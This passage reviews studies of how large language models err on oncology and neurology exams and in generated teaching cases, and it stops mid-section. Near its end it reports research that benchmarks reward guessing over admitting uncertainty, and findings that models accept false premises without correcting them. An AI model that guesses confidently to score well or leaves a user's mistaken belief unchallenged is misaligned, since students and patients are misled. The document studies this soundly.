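Huang, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking ChatGPT-4 on ACR Radiation Oncology In-Training (TXIT) Exam*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 an American exam for doctors training in radiotherapy. One question asked which type of tumour, as classified under the microscope, benefited most from the added chemotherapy in the PORTEC-3 trial. The correct answer was serous cancer, but ChatGPT-3.5 chose endometrioid cancer and ChatGPT-4 chose carcinosarcoma, which the trial had excluded. Both programs answered yes when asked whether they knew the trial, and briefly summarised it. When the researchers pasted in the trial paper's abstract, both chose the correct answer.

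*Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models* (Putz, Haderlein and colleagues, 2025; first published in a journal in 2024) uses this result as its example of GPT-4 lacking detail on important trials. The paper also reports that GPT-4 wrongly cited two trials, CATNON and RTOG 9802, as showing that the drug temozolomide improves survival in grade 2 gliomas, a type of brain tumour. RTOG 9802 tested a different combination of drugs, and CATNON included only higher-grade tumours. Both trials are real, so a student who checked only that they exist would have missed the error.

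Human teaching material also becomes outdated, as with the exam question on PORTEC-3. "Serous" is still the right answer to the question as written, but a tumour's appearance is an imperfect guide to its molecular group. In the 2025 analysis, 48 of 65 serous tumours were p53 abnormal, but only 48 of 99 p53 abnormal tumours were serous. Students who learned only the exam answer would miss about half of the patients in the group with the clearest benefit.

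A model can also give a false explanation for a correct answer. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered a question about radiotherapy after breast surgery, but supported its answer with results from the NSABP B-51 trial, whose final findings were not yet public. A study that scores only the chosen option would count this as a success, even though a student who asked for an explanation would have learned an invented result.

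### Exam scores from 2023

*Performance of Large Language Models on Medical Oncology Examination Questions* (Longwell, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 147 multiple-choice questions in 2023. Of these, 52 came from the American Society of Clinical Oncology and 75 from the European Society for Medical Oncology. Three oncologists wrote the other 20, in case the published questions had been in the models' training text. This study, too, tested the models' answers rather than teaching material.

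GPT-4 did best, with 125 correct answers (85.0%). GPT-3.5 got 60.5%, and the best of the six models with freely available weights got 59.2%. A model adapted to biomedical text got only 33.6%, so training on medical text did not make up for a weaker model. GPT-4 answered 17 of the 20 new questions correctly, also 85%, which suggests that it was not just repeating published answers.

GPT-4 made more errors on questions that depended on recent research. It got 11.3% of questions wrong when the necessary evidence was from before 2018, 15.0% when it was from 2018 or 2019, and 33.3% when it was from 2020 or later. Two questions needed evidence from after its training cut-off in September 2021, and it got both wrong. The newest group had only 21 questions, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 57%. But the trend was statistically significant, and it is worrying because a single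 trial can change the standard treatment in oncology.

Two oncologists then judged what would happen if a doctor acted on the 22 wrong answers. They gave 18 of them (about 12% of all 147 answers) a medium or high likelihood of moderate to severe harm. Four could have caused severe harm or death. One of these concerned a patient with bladder cancer whose kidneys had only partly recovered from an acute injury. GPT-4 recommended cisplatin chemotherapy before surgery, which is standard for this cancer but dangerous for a patient with such poor kidney function.

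In another wrong answer, GPT-4 recommended drugs that matched a patient's tumour mutation, but too early in her treatment. The patient, a woman with colon cancer that had spread, was responding to chemotherapy, but one of the drugs, oxaliplatin, had damaged her nerves. Her tumour had a BRAF V600E mutation, and GPT-4 recommended switching to drugs that target it. The right answer was to stop oxaliplatin and continue the other drugs, because the chemotherapy was still working.

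Not every answer marked wrong was a clear mistake. On one question about rectal cancer, the reviewers thought the disagreement reflected changing research and regional differences in practice. GPT-4 also corrected 12 of its 22 wrong answers when given a second attempt. That is little help to a student, who has no reason to ask again unless the first answer looks wrong.

In a larger comparison, Rydzewski and colleagues tested five models on 2,044 questions from seven years of American radiotherapy training exams, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a news site written by doctors. Accuracy ranged from 25.6%, about the same as guessing, to 68.7%. The researchers had human scores for the 2013 and 2014 exams. GPT-4 beat 69% of trainees on one and 89% on the other, and every other model scored below the median trainee.

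The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4, but all of them chose 3 or 4 for more than 94% of their answers, so a high rating was almost useless to the reader. However, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 81.1% when the researchers considered both its rating and whether it gave the same answer on repeated attempts.

Most of the models did better on statistics and cancer biology than on clinical questions, and all of them did worst on breast and gynaecological cancers, including endometrial cancer. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in ChatGPT-4, which got 41% of the gynaecology questions right, compared with 100% of the statistics questions. Both studies used the 2021 exam, so they do not independently confirm each other.

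### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A recent paper may report on older models. *Performance of large language models* (Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) gives results on cancer biology questions for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2.

In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology*, Dinc, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used the same 2021 exam as Huang and colleagues, which makes progress easier to see. GPT-5 answered 92.8% of the questions correctly without searching the web, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4 and 62.1% for GPT-3.5. On questions about radiation dose, GPT-5 scored 87.5% and GPT-4 scored 59.4%. GPT-5's gynaecology score was again low, at 75.0%, but far above GPT-4's.

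Progress on named trials is harder to measure because the published scores for GPT-4 differ. GPT-5 answered 13 of the 14 questions about particular trials or staging systems correctly. Dinc and colleagues give GPT-4's score on these questions as 85.7%, but Huang and colleagues had reported 53.85% for GPT-4 on trial and guideline questions. The gain could therefore be one question or several, depending on which baseline is right.

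The same team gave GPT-5 60 real patients' cases and asked for a treatment plan. Four senior radiotherapy specialists rated the plans, with average scores of 3.24 out of 4 for correctness and 3.59 for completeness. Their comments describe the faults that the exam could not detect:

- For a patient with rectal cancer, the plan left out biomarker testing, which increasingly affects the choice of treatment.
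- For one patient whose cancer had spread to the brain, it proposed two immunotherapy drugs at doses that did not match the guidelines, and for another it recommended treatment before a biopsy had confirmed the diagnosis.
- One plan for high-precision radiotherapy mixed outdated regimens with correct ones.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. The specialists rated a two-line summary of each plan, so GPT-5 may have dropped some details to save space. They also agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. Exactly one of the four flagged a hallucination in 24 of the 60 cases, and no two specialists flagged the same case. The figures do not show whether single specialists noticed errors that the others missed or whether the specialists used the word "hallucination" differently.

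*Benchmark-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT and Gemini in Radiation Oncology* (Mohammed, Kruschel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini in January 2026. GPT-5.2 answered 66 of 70 multiple-choice questions correctly and Gemini 68. These scores understate the models' performance, because the researchers found errors in the answer key. In one question, both models classed a vulvar cancer that had spread to a lymph node as stage III, in line with current rules, but the key gave a lower stage. In another, GPT-5.2 chose the correct lymph node category but was marked wrong, while Gemini gave the same wrong answer as the key and was marked right.

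A third disputed question concerned a trial of chemotherapy and radiotherapy before surgery for cancer where the gullet meets the stomach. According to the key, the combination improved both tumour response and survival. Both models chose a different answer, and the difference in survival was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Of the four GPT-5.2 answers marked wrong, only one, on a physics question, was clearly the model's error. At this level of accuracy, specialists need to check the answer key as well as the answers, and the same applies when a teacher reuses an old question bank.

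Three radiotherapy specialists also rated the models' answers to 25 open questions. Correctness averaged 4.71 out of 5 for GPT-5.2 and 4.67 for Gemini, and no score was below 3. The lower scores reflected small factual errors and poor judgement about priorities. In a prostate cancer case, one answer suggested that the patient's PSA, a blood marker of the disease, had fallen below 0.1 ng/ml after surgery, although it had stayed above that level. Both models sometimes overstated the case for armpit radiotherapy in breast cancer, including for patients with one to three affected lymph nodes, for whom doctors increasingly decide individually. For a patient with advanced lung cancer who was too unwell for the usual treatment, both models correctly noted that giving chemotherapy and radiotherapy together was generally not feasible. They then concentrated on which cancer treatments to use, and gave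 too little weight to first establishing whether the patient's poor condition was due to the tumour and might improve, or was due to other illnesses.

Multiple-choice scores have a further weakness, because a model can recognise the right answer on a list without being able to reach it alone, as it must when a student asks a question in a chat program without offering options. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of five models from 2024 on radiotherapy physics. All five performed at expert level, but their scores dropped notably when the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above".

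Models do much worse when they have to find out which conditions apply. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case began with a short description, and the model had to request test results one at a time, over three rounds, before it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. This study tested clinical reasoning, not teaching material, and its cases were harder than most that students see.

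In the first two rounds, models obtained about 57% of the information available. In the third, when genetic results became available, they obtained only about 26%. The share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 48.7% in the first round to 41.6% in the third, while partly correct ones became more common. Usually the model had the right disease but not the subtype. In one case, most models recognised acute myeloid leukaemia but did not give the full current classification, which places it in a high-risk genetic group and so affects treatment. Another language model did the scoring, and the researchers checked its scores against one experienced haematologist's judgement.

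Newer models have mostly closed the gaps in factual knowledge that Longwell and colleagues found in 2023, at least on exams. The remaining errors look more like the invented sentence about PORTEC-3, which is right in general but omits the condition that matters for this patient. The evidence is still thin, because the exam scores and the ratings of open answers come from different questions and reviewers.

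### When the question itself contains a mistake

Exam questions give a model sound facts, but students' questions often contain errors because students ask about what they have misunderstood. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how models answer questions that contain false assumptions. It began with 25 real questions from a cancer support website. Doctors rated GPT-4-Turbo's answers 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for answers by medical social workers. But the models often answered without correcting a mistaken belief in the question.

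In one example, the child of a 70-year-old woman with advanced lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, asked a model what to expect. The woman's companions had told her that there would be no treatment because the disease was so advanced. The model described comfort care but did not mention that some advanced lymphomas are curable.

To test this, the researchers collected 994 common myths about cancer. A language model turned each myth into patients' questions that assumed it was true, and then answered them. Another model judged whether each answer corrected the myth. The researchers kept questions whose answers had not corrected the myth, and doctors approved 585 of them for the final test. Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected the false belief in 27.2% of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 19.8%, GPT-4-Turbo in 15.4% and GPT-4o in 5.8%. A system in which several copies of a model take the roles of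 doctors and discuss the case did so in 2.2%.

The test includes only questions that a model had already failed, so these percentages don't measure how often models miss false beliefs in ordinary use. About half of the questions came from the run with GPT-4o, which helps explain its low score. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the questions took the point of view of patients and relatives, not students. The test does show that medical knowledge is not enough to make a model challenge a false premise, since GPT-4-Turbo gave the best-rated answers to real questions but did not challenge most of the myths.

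An uncorrected premise can mislead a student more than a wrong fact can. Suppose a student believes that PORTEC-3 found a benefit in every molecular group, and asks why chemotherapy works so well in mismatch repair deficient endometrial cancer. A model that accepts the premise might explain how cisplatin damages DNA and why cells with faulty repair could be vulnerable. This plausible explanation would make the student more certain of something the trial did not find. The question "Did chemotherapy help in this group?" does not assume a benefit, so the model can answer no without having to correct the student.

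A teacher can make the same mistake in a prompt, for example by asking for a case in which a woman with a POLE-mutated tumour needs chemotherapy because her cancer is high-risk. If the model writes the case as requested, the case will teach that doubtful claim, and a reviewer who checks only whether the text follows the prompt will find nothing wrong.

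## What do models get wrong in neurology?

The educator warned the CaseMaster team that LLMs miss crucial nuances in both oncology and neurology. The missing detail in neurology often concerns the diagnosis, whereas in oncology it is usually a condition on a treatment. Neurology students learn to use examination signs to locate the damage and the speed of onset to narrow down the cause. They then compare the findings with diagnostic criteria, which expert panels revise every few years.

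### Where the damage is and how fast it came

The answer to a neurology case can depend on a single sign, as in a practice case used in *Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model* (Fruitman, Severin and colleagues, 2026). A patient drinks alcohol, goes to bed with a normal arm and wakes with a weak wrist. The back of the hand is partly numb, and the reflexes are reduced at the triceps and at the brachioradialis, a forearm muscle. These signs point to the radial nerve, and the reduced triceps reflex places the damage above the spiral groove, a channel in the upper arm bone, because most of the nerve's branches to the triceps leave it above that point. If a model wrote the same case with a normal triceps reflex, the signs would point to a lower site, and a student who reasoned correctly would disagree with the answer key.

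Timing matters just as much, because a vignette with the right signs on the wrong timeline describes a different illness. Zouakia and colleagues found unrealistic timelines, among other faults, in generated cases. Strokes usually begin suddenly. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, typically causes weakness that climbs from the legs over days, often after an infection. An attack of multiple sclerosis lasts at least 24 hours, according to Cleveland Clinic's *How is multiple sclerosis diagnosed?*, and the disease must worsen for at least 12 months to count as progressive.

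Studies of how well models locate neurological damage have mostly used stroke cases. The review *Large language models for neurology* describes a test of GPT-4 on 46 stroke vignettes from published cases. The model scored 0.85 out of 1 for identifying the region of the brain and 0.74 for the side. It did worst on the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. Each half of the cerebellum controls its own side of the body, so the familiar rule that damage affects the opposite side, which holds for the cerebrum, gives the wrong answer there. Most of the model's errors came from incomplete information or gaps in reasoning, and few came from invented facts.

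*Validation of an AI-Powered Educational Platform for Neuroanatomical Localization* (Fagundes, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 36 stroke vignettes. Gemini 3.0 Pro got 34 right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 33 and GPT-5.2 got 23. GPT-5.2 and Claude each hallucinated in one case and Gemini in none, so hallucination can explain at most one of GPT-5.2's 13 wrong answers.

In the same study, the 62 students and doctors who worked through cases with the team's teaching tool still gave 181 wrong answers, mostly by confusing similar syndromes. Benedikt syndrome and Claude syndrome are one such pair. Both result from midbrain damage and impair eye movement on one side and limb control on the other. A tremor in the limbs suggests Benedikt, and clumsiness without tremor suggests Claude. If a generated case describes the limbs only as "affected", either diagnosis fits.

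### A sentence about multiple sclerosis

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain, spinal cord and optic nerves. No single test proves it, so doctors use the McDonald criteria, first published in 2001 and revised several times since. The criteria were built on two ideas. Dissemination in space means that the patient has lesions, or areas of damage, in more than one typical region of the nervous system. Dissemination in time means that the damage occurred at different times. A second attack or a new lesion on a later scan can show this, as can a single scan in which only some lesions take up a contrast dye that marks them as recent.

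The following sentence is invented, not the output of any model:

> A doctor can diagnose multiple sclerosis only after showing that the lesions are disseminated in both space and time, although oligoclonal bands in the spinal fluid can take the place of dissemination in time.

Oligoclonal bands are antibodies that appear in the spinal fluid but not in the blood. The sentence is a fair summary of the 2017 criteria. *Degenerative Cervical Myelopathy Diagnosis and Its Differentiation from Neurological Mimics* reports that under those criteria, dissemination in space required lesions in at least two of four regions: around the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, in or next to the cortex, in the brainstem or cerebellum, and in the spinal cord.

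The rule that a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis always requires evidence of dissemination in time has been out of date since *Diagnosis of multiple sclerosis* (Montalban, Lebrun-Frenay et al., 2025) presented the 2024 revision of the McDonald criteria. The revision added the optic nerve as a fifth region for dissemination in space, which still requires lesions in at least two regions. A patient with a typical clinical presentation and typical lesions in at least four regions no longer needs evidence of dissemination in time.

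In a hypothetical case, a 29-year-old woman has an attack of partial myelitis, which is inflammation of part of the spinal cord. Her legs become numb and weak over three days and recover over several weeks. She had no fever or infection and no previous neurological symptoms. An MRI scan two months later shows typical lesions around the ventricles, next to the cortex, in the brainstem and in the spinal cord, none of which takes up the contrast dye. She has no earlier scan for comparison, nobody has tested her spinal fluid, and her doctors have found no better explanation.

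A student who follows the invented sentence would find lesions in four regions, which meets the criterion for dissemination in space. The student would find no evidence of dissemination in time, because the patient has had one attack and has no new lesion and no recent lesion beside older ones. Oligoclonal bands could substitute for that evidence, but her spinal fluid has not been tested. The student would conclude that she has a clinically isolated syndrome, a first attack that does not yet meet the criteria, and would order a spinal fluid test or wait for another scan.

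Under the current criteria she has multiple sclerosis. Montalban and colleagues' rule for four regions applies to her because partial myelitis is a typical attack. Cleveland Clinic's table for its own doctors gives the same result, since it requires no further features when four or five regions are affected.

Small differences between patients change the answer. In every case in the table, nothing else explains the findings better, and the patient has had a typical first attack unless otherwise noted.

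| Patient | 2017 criteria | 2024 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions in four regions, no other evidence | Not yet multiple sclerosis | Multiple sclerosis |
| Lesions in two of the original four regions, with oligoclonal bands | Multiple sclerosis | Multiple sclerosis |
| Lesions in two of the original four regions, no other evidence | Not yet | Not yet |
| Lesions around the ventricles and in one optic nerve, with oligoclonal bands | Not yet | Multiple sclerosis |
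| Lesions in four regions found by chance, no symptoms, no other evidence | Not yet | Not yet |

The third row shows why it would also be wrong to correct the invented sentence by writing that dissemination in time no longer matters. People make this mistake too. One slide in the official presentation of the criteria has the heading "DIT is no longer needed for diagnosis", where DIT stands for dissemination in time. Another slide in the same deck limits the change to "specific situations". A more careful version of the sentence might be:

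After a typical attack with no better explanation, typical lesions in at least four of five regions are enough to diagnose multiple sclerosis. If only two or three regions are affected, the diagnosis also requires dissemination in time, a positive spinal fluid test or the central vein sign.

The central vein sign is a small vein that runs through the middle of a lesion on certain MRI scans. It is common in multiple sclerosis and much rarer in the white spots caused by migraine or blocked small vessels. Even the longer version leaves out patients with one affected region, who need a combination of findings, and patients without symptoms. It also leaves out people aged 50 or over and those with vascular risk factors such as high blood pressure, for whom Montalban and colleagues strongly recommend an additional feature, such as a spinal cord lesion, before a doctor confirms the diagnosis.

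### How many patients the old rule gets wrong

Brownlee, Maccarrone and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the 2024 McDonald Criteria in Patients Under Evaluation*, applied the 2017 and 2024 criteria to 274 patients in London with suspected multiple sclerosis and no other diagnosis. After the first round of tests, 172 met the 2017 criteria and 220 met the 2024 criteria. Of the 48 extra patients, 15 qualified because they had lesions in four or more regions, like the woman in the example, and 10 because the optic nerve now counts as a region. The other 23 had no symptoms or only non-specific ones.

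The outdated sentence therefore gives the same result as the current rule for most patients. In *Implementing the 2024 revision of the McDonald diagnostic criteria for multiple sclerosis*, a German expert panel (Wattjes, Bayas and colleagues, 2026) likewise expects that doctors could still diagnose the vast majority of patients by the 2017 approach. The error is hard to spot because a student could work through many practice cases before meeting one in which the two versions give different results.

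Doctors using the current criteria may also diagnose some people too readily. In the London study, about 42% of the patients who did not meet the 2017 criteria at their last follow-up had met the 2024 criteria at the start. But Brownlee and colleagues followed patients for only 15 months on average and used the 2017 criteria as the reference standard. Some of these patients may have the disease but not yet meet the 2017 criteria, and others may never have another attack. A teacher can reasonably explain this disagreement to students, but a case that uses the 2017 criteria without giving their date leaves it out.

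A summary can also lose the requirement that no other disease explains the findings better. The London team first excluded 73 patients with other diagnoses, most often migraine or functional neurological disorder (symptoms caused by how the nervous system works, not by structural damage). Two of the 73, one with a brain tumour and one with an inflammatory disease other than multiple sclerosis, had scans that could have satisfied either version of the criteria. A student who learned only to count regions would have diagnosed both with multiple sclerosis.

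### Board-style questions by subspecialty

Models' scores on neurology exams have improved quickly but unevenly. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 16 neurology residents on the same 107 multiple-choice questions. Neurologists wrote the questions for the study, which reduces the chance that the models had seen them in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the residents and three of the models.

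| Subspecialty | Questions | Residents | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 | ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroanatomy | 25 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Neuroimmunology | 14 | 66.1 | 100 | 64.3 | 100 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 17 | 50.4 | 47.1 | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| Movement disorders | 13 | 72.6 | 53.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Vascular neurology | 13 | 58.1 | 61.5 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Epilepsy | 8 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
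| Infections of the nervous system | 17 | 69.3 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 70.6 |
| All | 107 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 84.1 |

The older models did much worse. ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's Bard all scored between 53% and 57%, and the first Gemini scored 39.3%. ChatGPT-4o, which is not in the table, scored 81.3%, with only three fewer correct answers than ChatGPT-5.

Scores for single subspecialties are much less reliable than the totals because each covers few questions. In epilepsy, one question is worth 12.5 percentage points. Bard, one of the weakest models overall, scored highest in vascular neurology, with 11 correct answers to ChatGPT-5's 10. The clearest pattern is that ChatGPT-5 was far ahead of the residents in neuroanatomy, neuroimmunology and neuromuscular disease, but less than one question ahead in movement disorders, epilepsy and infections.

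ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 correctly answered all 14 questions on neuroimmunology, which includes multiple sclerosis. But an answer key can be wrong, as some were for the radiotherapy questions. If a neurologist wrote a question on the McDonald criteria before their 2024 revision, a model that knew only the older criteria would still be marked correct.

ChatGPT-5's near-perfect score in neuroanatomy also contrasts with GPT-5.2's 23 out of 36 on the stroke vignettes. The models, cases and scoring differed, so the results are not directly comparable. But the list of answer options may have helped ChatGPT-5, as it helped the models in the radiotherapy physics test.

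The models also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, but the ratings were almost useless for judging whether an answer was correct. For ChatGPT-5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.09, where 0 means no relationship. A student who checked only the less confident answers would not have caught more errors than one who checked at random.

### Neurology text written without a source

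The most recent study of generated neurology questions is one of the least encouraging. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, gave seven current models the same 60 question-writing tasks, each specifying the topic, difficulty and type of thinking required. The models could not search the web and had no guideline or sample case to work from. Two clinicians rated all 420 questions without knowing which model had written each one.

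| Model | Questions with a correct answer key, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Claude-5 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 | 57 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57 |
| Gemini-3.5 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 43 |
| Doubao-2.1 | 37 |

Under a strict definition, 69 of the 420 answer keys were wrong. An answer also counted as wrong if the explanation did not support it well enough or another option was equally defensible. The reviewers gave priority to newer recommendations where sources disagreed, so an epilepsy question could lose marks for relying on a seizure classification superseded by the International League Against Epilepsy's 2025 revision.

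Many questions with a correct answer key still needed substantial revision. The clinicians judged that only two of the 420 questions, both by GPT-5.6, could go to students unchanged, while 119 needed minor revision and 299 needed substantial revision. Only 69 answer keys were wrong, so at least 230 of those 299 questions had a correct one. Poor distractors were a common reason, with typical ratings of 2 or 3 out of 5 for every model. Damor and colleagues found the same weakness in endodontics questions by Claude Sonnet 5. However, the figure of 299 partly reflects the scale, because Li and colleagues classed every question with a usability score of 3 or lower as needing substantial revision.

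Models can diagnose an unusual case correctly and still miss what is particular to the patient. In April 2025, Bentley, Ridout and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, gave ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a published case of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The patient also had spinal epidural lipomatosis, a build-up of fat in the spinal canal that can cause similar weakness. All three models recognised Guillain-Barré and recommended standard treatments. But their plans hardly took account of the lipomatosis, for example in rehabilitation, and their follow-up advice was general and had no timeline.

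Four neurologists gave these plans average scores between 17.25 and 18.5 out of 20, but their individual scores varied widely. One gave ChatGPT's plan 12, and two others gave it 20. The study covered only one case, so it cannot show how often models leave out such details, but a teaching case would pass omissions like these on to students.

Stroke texts have had better ratings, but for a different audience. Yoon, Seo and Kim (2026), in *AI-driven Medical Care*, compared texts by a neurologist, ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3 on two scenarios, a stroke from a clot that formed in the heart and a stroke from a narrowed large artery. Survey participants rated ChatGPT's text the most accurate in both, followed by Claude's and then the neurologist's.

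These texts were written to educate patients, and the researchers concluded that the models could explain stroke to "non-experts". Such a text can leave out exceptions that a medical student must learn. The participants' attitudes also affected some ratings, as those who approved of using LLMs in healthcare scored ChatGPT's texts higher for comprehensiveness and for how well they conveyed information. A high accuracy rating in a survey like this is weak evidence that a text is correct and no evidence about whether it lacks specialist nuance.

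### Text that starts from a finished case

Models do better when a specialist has already supplied the medical facts. Gao, Gheihman and colleagues (2025), in *Creating Online Interactive Case-Based Learning Experiences From Educational Case Reports*, turned three published neurology cases into interactive ones: Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (a fatal brain disease) that began with nerve damage in the limbs, an inherited disorder of balance and coordination, and a lymphoma that had invaded the nerves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condensed each article into a script of about 450 words. Two neurology fellows who had not read the cases then took a history, asked for examination findings and requested tests, and GPT-4o answered them using the script.

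The fellows asked 210 questions, and a neurologist on the research team checked every response. He judged 206 of them appropriate:

- In 156, GPT-4o correctly gave information from the script.
- In 24, it correctly replied that it did not have the information.
- In 26, it added something that was not in the case.

The other four responses were omissions. GPT-4o replied that it had no result for three blood tests and one recording of the brain's electrical activity, because Claude had dropped these results when it condensed the published cases. The blood tests were normal, and none of the four results was essential to the diagnosis. Normal results still have teaching value because they help students rule out other diseases.

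The additions filled gaps where a fellow asked about something the script did not cover. The researchers give patients' names as an example of fictional detail in the scripts, and a made-up name does no harm. The neurologist judged all 26 additions medically plausible or appropriate to the case, and both fellows could complete all three cases, so the added content does not seem to have mattered.

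But an invented detail can be plausible and still misleading. Suppose a student asks the patient with the inherited disorder whether either parent had trouble walking, and the script does not cover it. "No" is a believable answer, but it counts against an inherited disease and could steer the student away from the diagnosis. To catch this, a reviewer would have to check what each invented answer implies, as well as whether it could be true. Gao and colleagues report no hallucinations because they counted only inaccurate information. If they had counted every invented detail, GPT-4o would have hallucinated in 26 of its 182 answers (14%).

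Models have also given good feedback on students' work when they received the right answers in advance. Fruitman and colleagues used the same teaching platform and five neurology cases, including the one about the weak wrist. Four medical students completed all five cases, producing 20 transcripts. GPT-4o and human experts then commented on two parts of each transcript, the first covering the history, examination and tests and the second covering the student's diagnosis and plan. Neurology teachers scored the quality of the comments without knowing their source.

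GPT-4o's comments on the first part scored higher than the experts', and there was no significant difference on the second. On the first part, GPT-4o mentioned the key learning points in its comments on all 20 transcripts, while the experts did so in 39 of 60 comments. Both had the list of key points, but GPT-4o also had a summary of how many questions of each type the student had asked. The experts had to work that out from the transcript.

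The sample was tiny, and the four students were members of the research team. The quality scores measured whether comments were specific and useful, not whether they were medically correct. A medical education consultant checked GPT-4o's 40 comments for accuracy and found no mistakes. Even if the comments were independent, that result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

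### Comparing the two kinds of text

GPT-4o made no false statements in the 182 answers based on published cases and no mistakes in 40 comments based on teachers' key points. The newer models in the epilepsy study, which had no source material to work from, wrote wrong answer keys for 69 of 420 questions. Better models cannot explain the difference, because the older model had the better results.

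Some of the difference comes from the task, since reading a test result from a script is much easier than writing a question with three believable wrong options. The reviewers in the epilepsy study also applied stricter standards. A fair test would give a model the same task with and without a source.

Fagundes and colleagues built a teaching tool that searches 619 entries on stroke syndromes, which they compiled from published research, and passes the best matches to Gemini Flash 3. The tool solved all 36 vignettes, while Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 34 without the entries. Giving a model trusted text probably helps, but a difference of two vignettes could be chance, and the team also wrote the vignettes and the answer key.

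Text based on a source also repeats the source's mistakes. Suppose a journal had published the case of the 29-year-old woman in 2022 with a diagnosis of clinically isolated syndrome, which was correct at the time. An interactive version could reproduce every finding and get a perfect score from a reviewer who compared it with the article, but it would still teach the 2017 rule. A program that gave feedback from the article's key points would mark down a student who answered "multiple sclerosis".

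## Why do models leave out what a specialist would add?

The models that wrote wrong answer keys for epilepsy questions had no source text, so they may have lacked some of the facts. Missing facts don't explain every error, though, because models also leave out qualifying conditions that are in the text they are summarising, and sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from facts in the prompt.

### Facts that appear only once in the training text

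Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the collection were true, and that current post-training fails to remove them. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

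The argument concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from the rest of its training text, so the text has to include the date itself. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many are missing from it. Alan Turing devised the method, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of later birthday questions will concern people whose birthday is not in the text, and a model that answers them has to guess among 365 dates.

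Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate after pretraining, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of statements, and w is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The last term, d, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. Suppose 20 million of 100 million birthday statements give a date that appears only once. Then s is 0.20, 2/w is 2/364 or about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. If d is zero, the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of the argument, which did not account for users' questions or the answer "I don't know".

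The details a specialist would add are often facts that appear in few texts. The main result of a cancer trial appears in guidelines, textbooks and lecture notes, while the result for one molecular subgroup may appear in only a handful of papers. GPT-4's mistake about PORTEC-3 fits this pattern. The model could summarise the trial but chose a tumour type that the trial had excluded.

The formula applies less well to medicine than to birthdays. If a question has only ten plausible wrong answers, 2/w is 0.2, which cancels the whole 20% and leaves no guaranteed error rate. Many medical questions have fewer than ten. Medical facts also follow patterns, so a model can often infer from how the body removes a drug that it is risky in kidney failure. Kalai and colleagues did not test medical questions, and their formula counts only false answers, so a model that gives a trial's main result but leaves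 out the subgroups has made no error. Rarity may still explain the omission, because a model gives a low probability to a qualification that seldom follows a statement in its training text.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a model that was 75% sure would lose 1.5 points on average by answering.

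*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scoring can matter. It tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed, with "I don't know" as an option. GPT-5 answered 70.7% correctly and GPT-4o only 45.0%. But GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 36.7% of the questions and GPT-5 for 2.5%, and GPT-5 chose a wrong option almost twice as often (17.9% against 9.3%). With a penalty of nine points for each wrong answer, GPT-4o would score higher. The comparison does not prove that benchmarks caused GPT-5 to guess more, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to object to the guessing.

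### Questions that leave out the patient group

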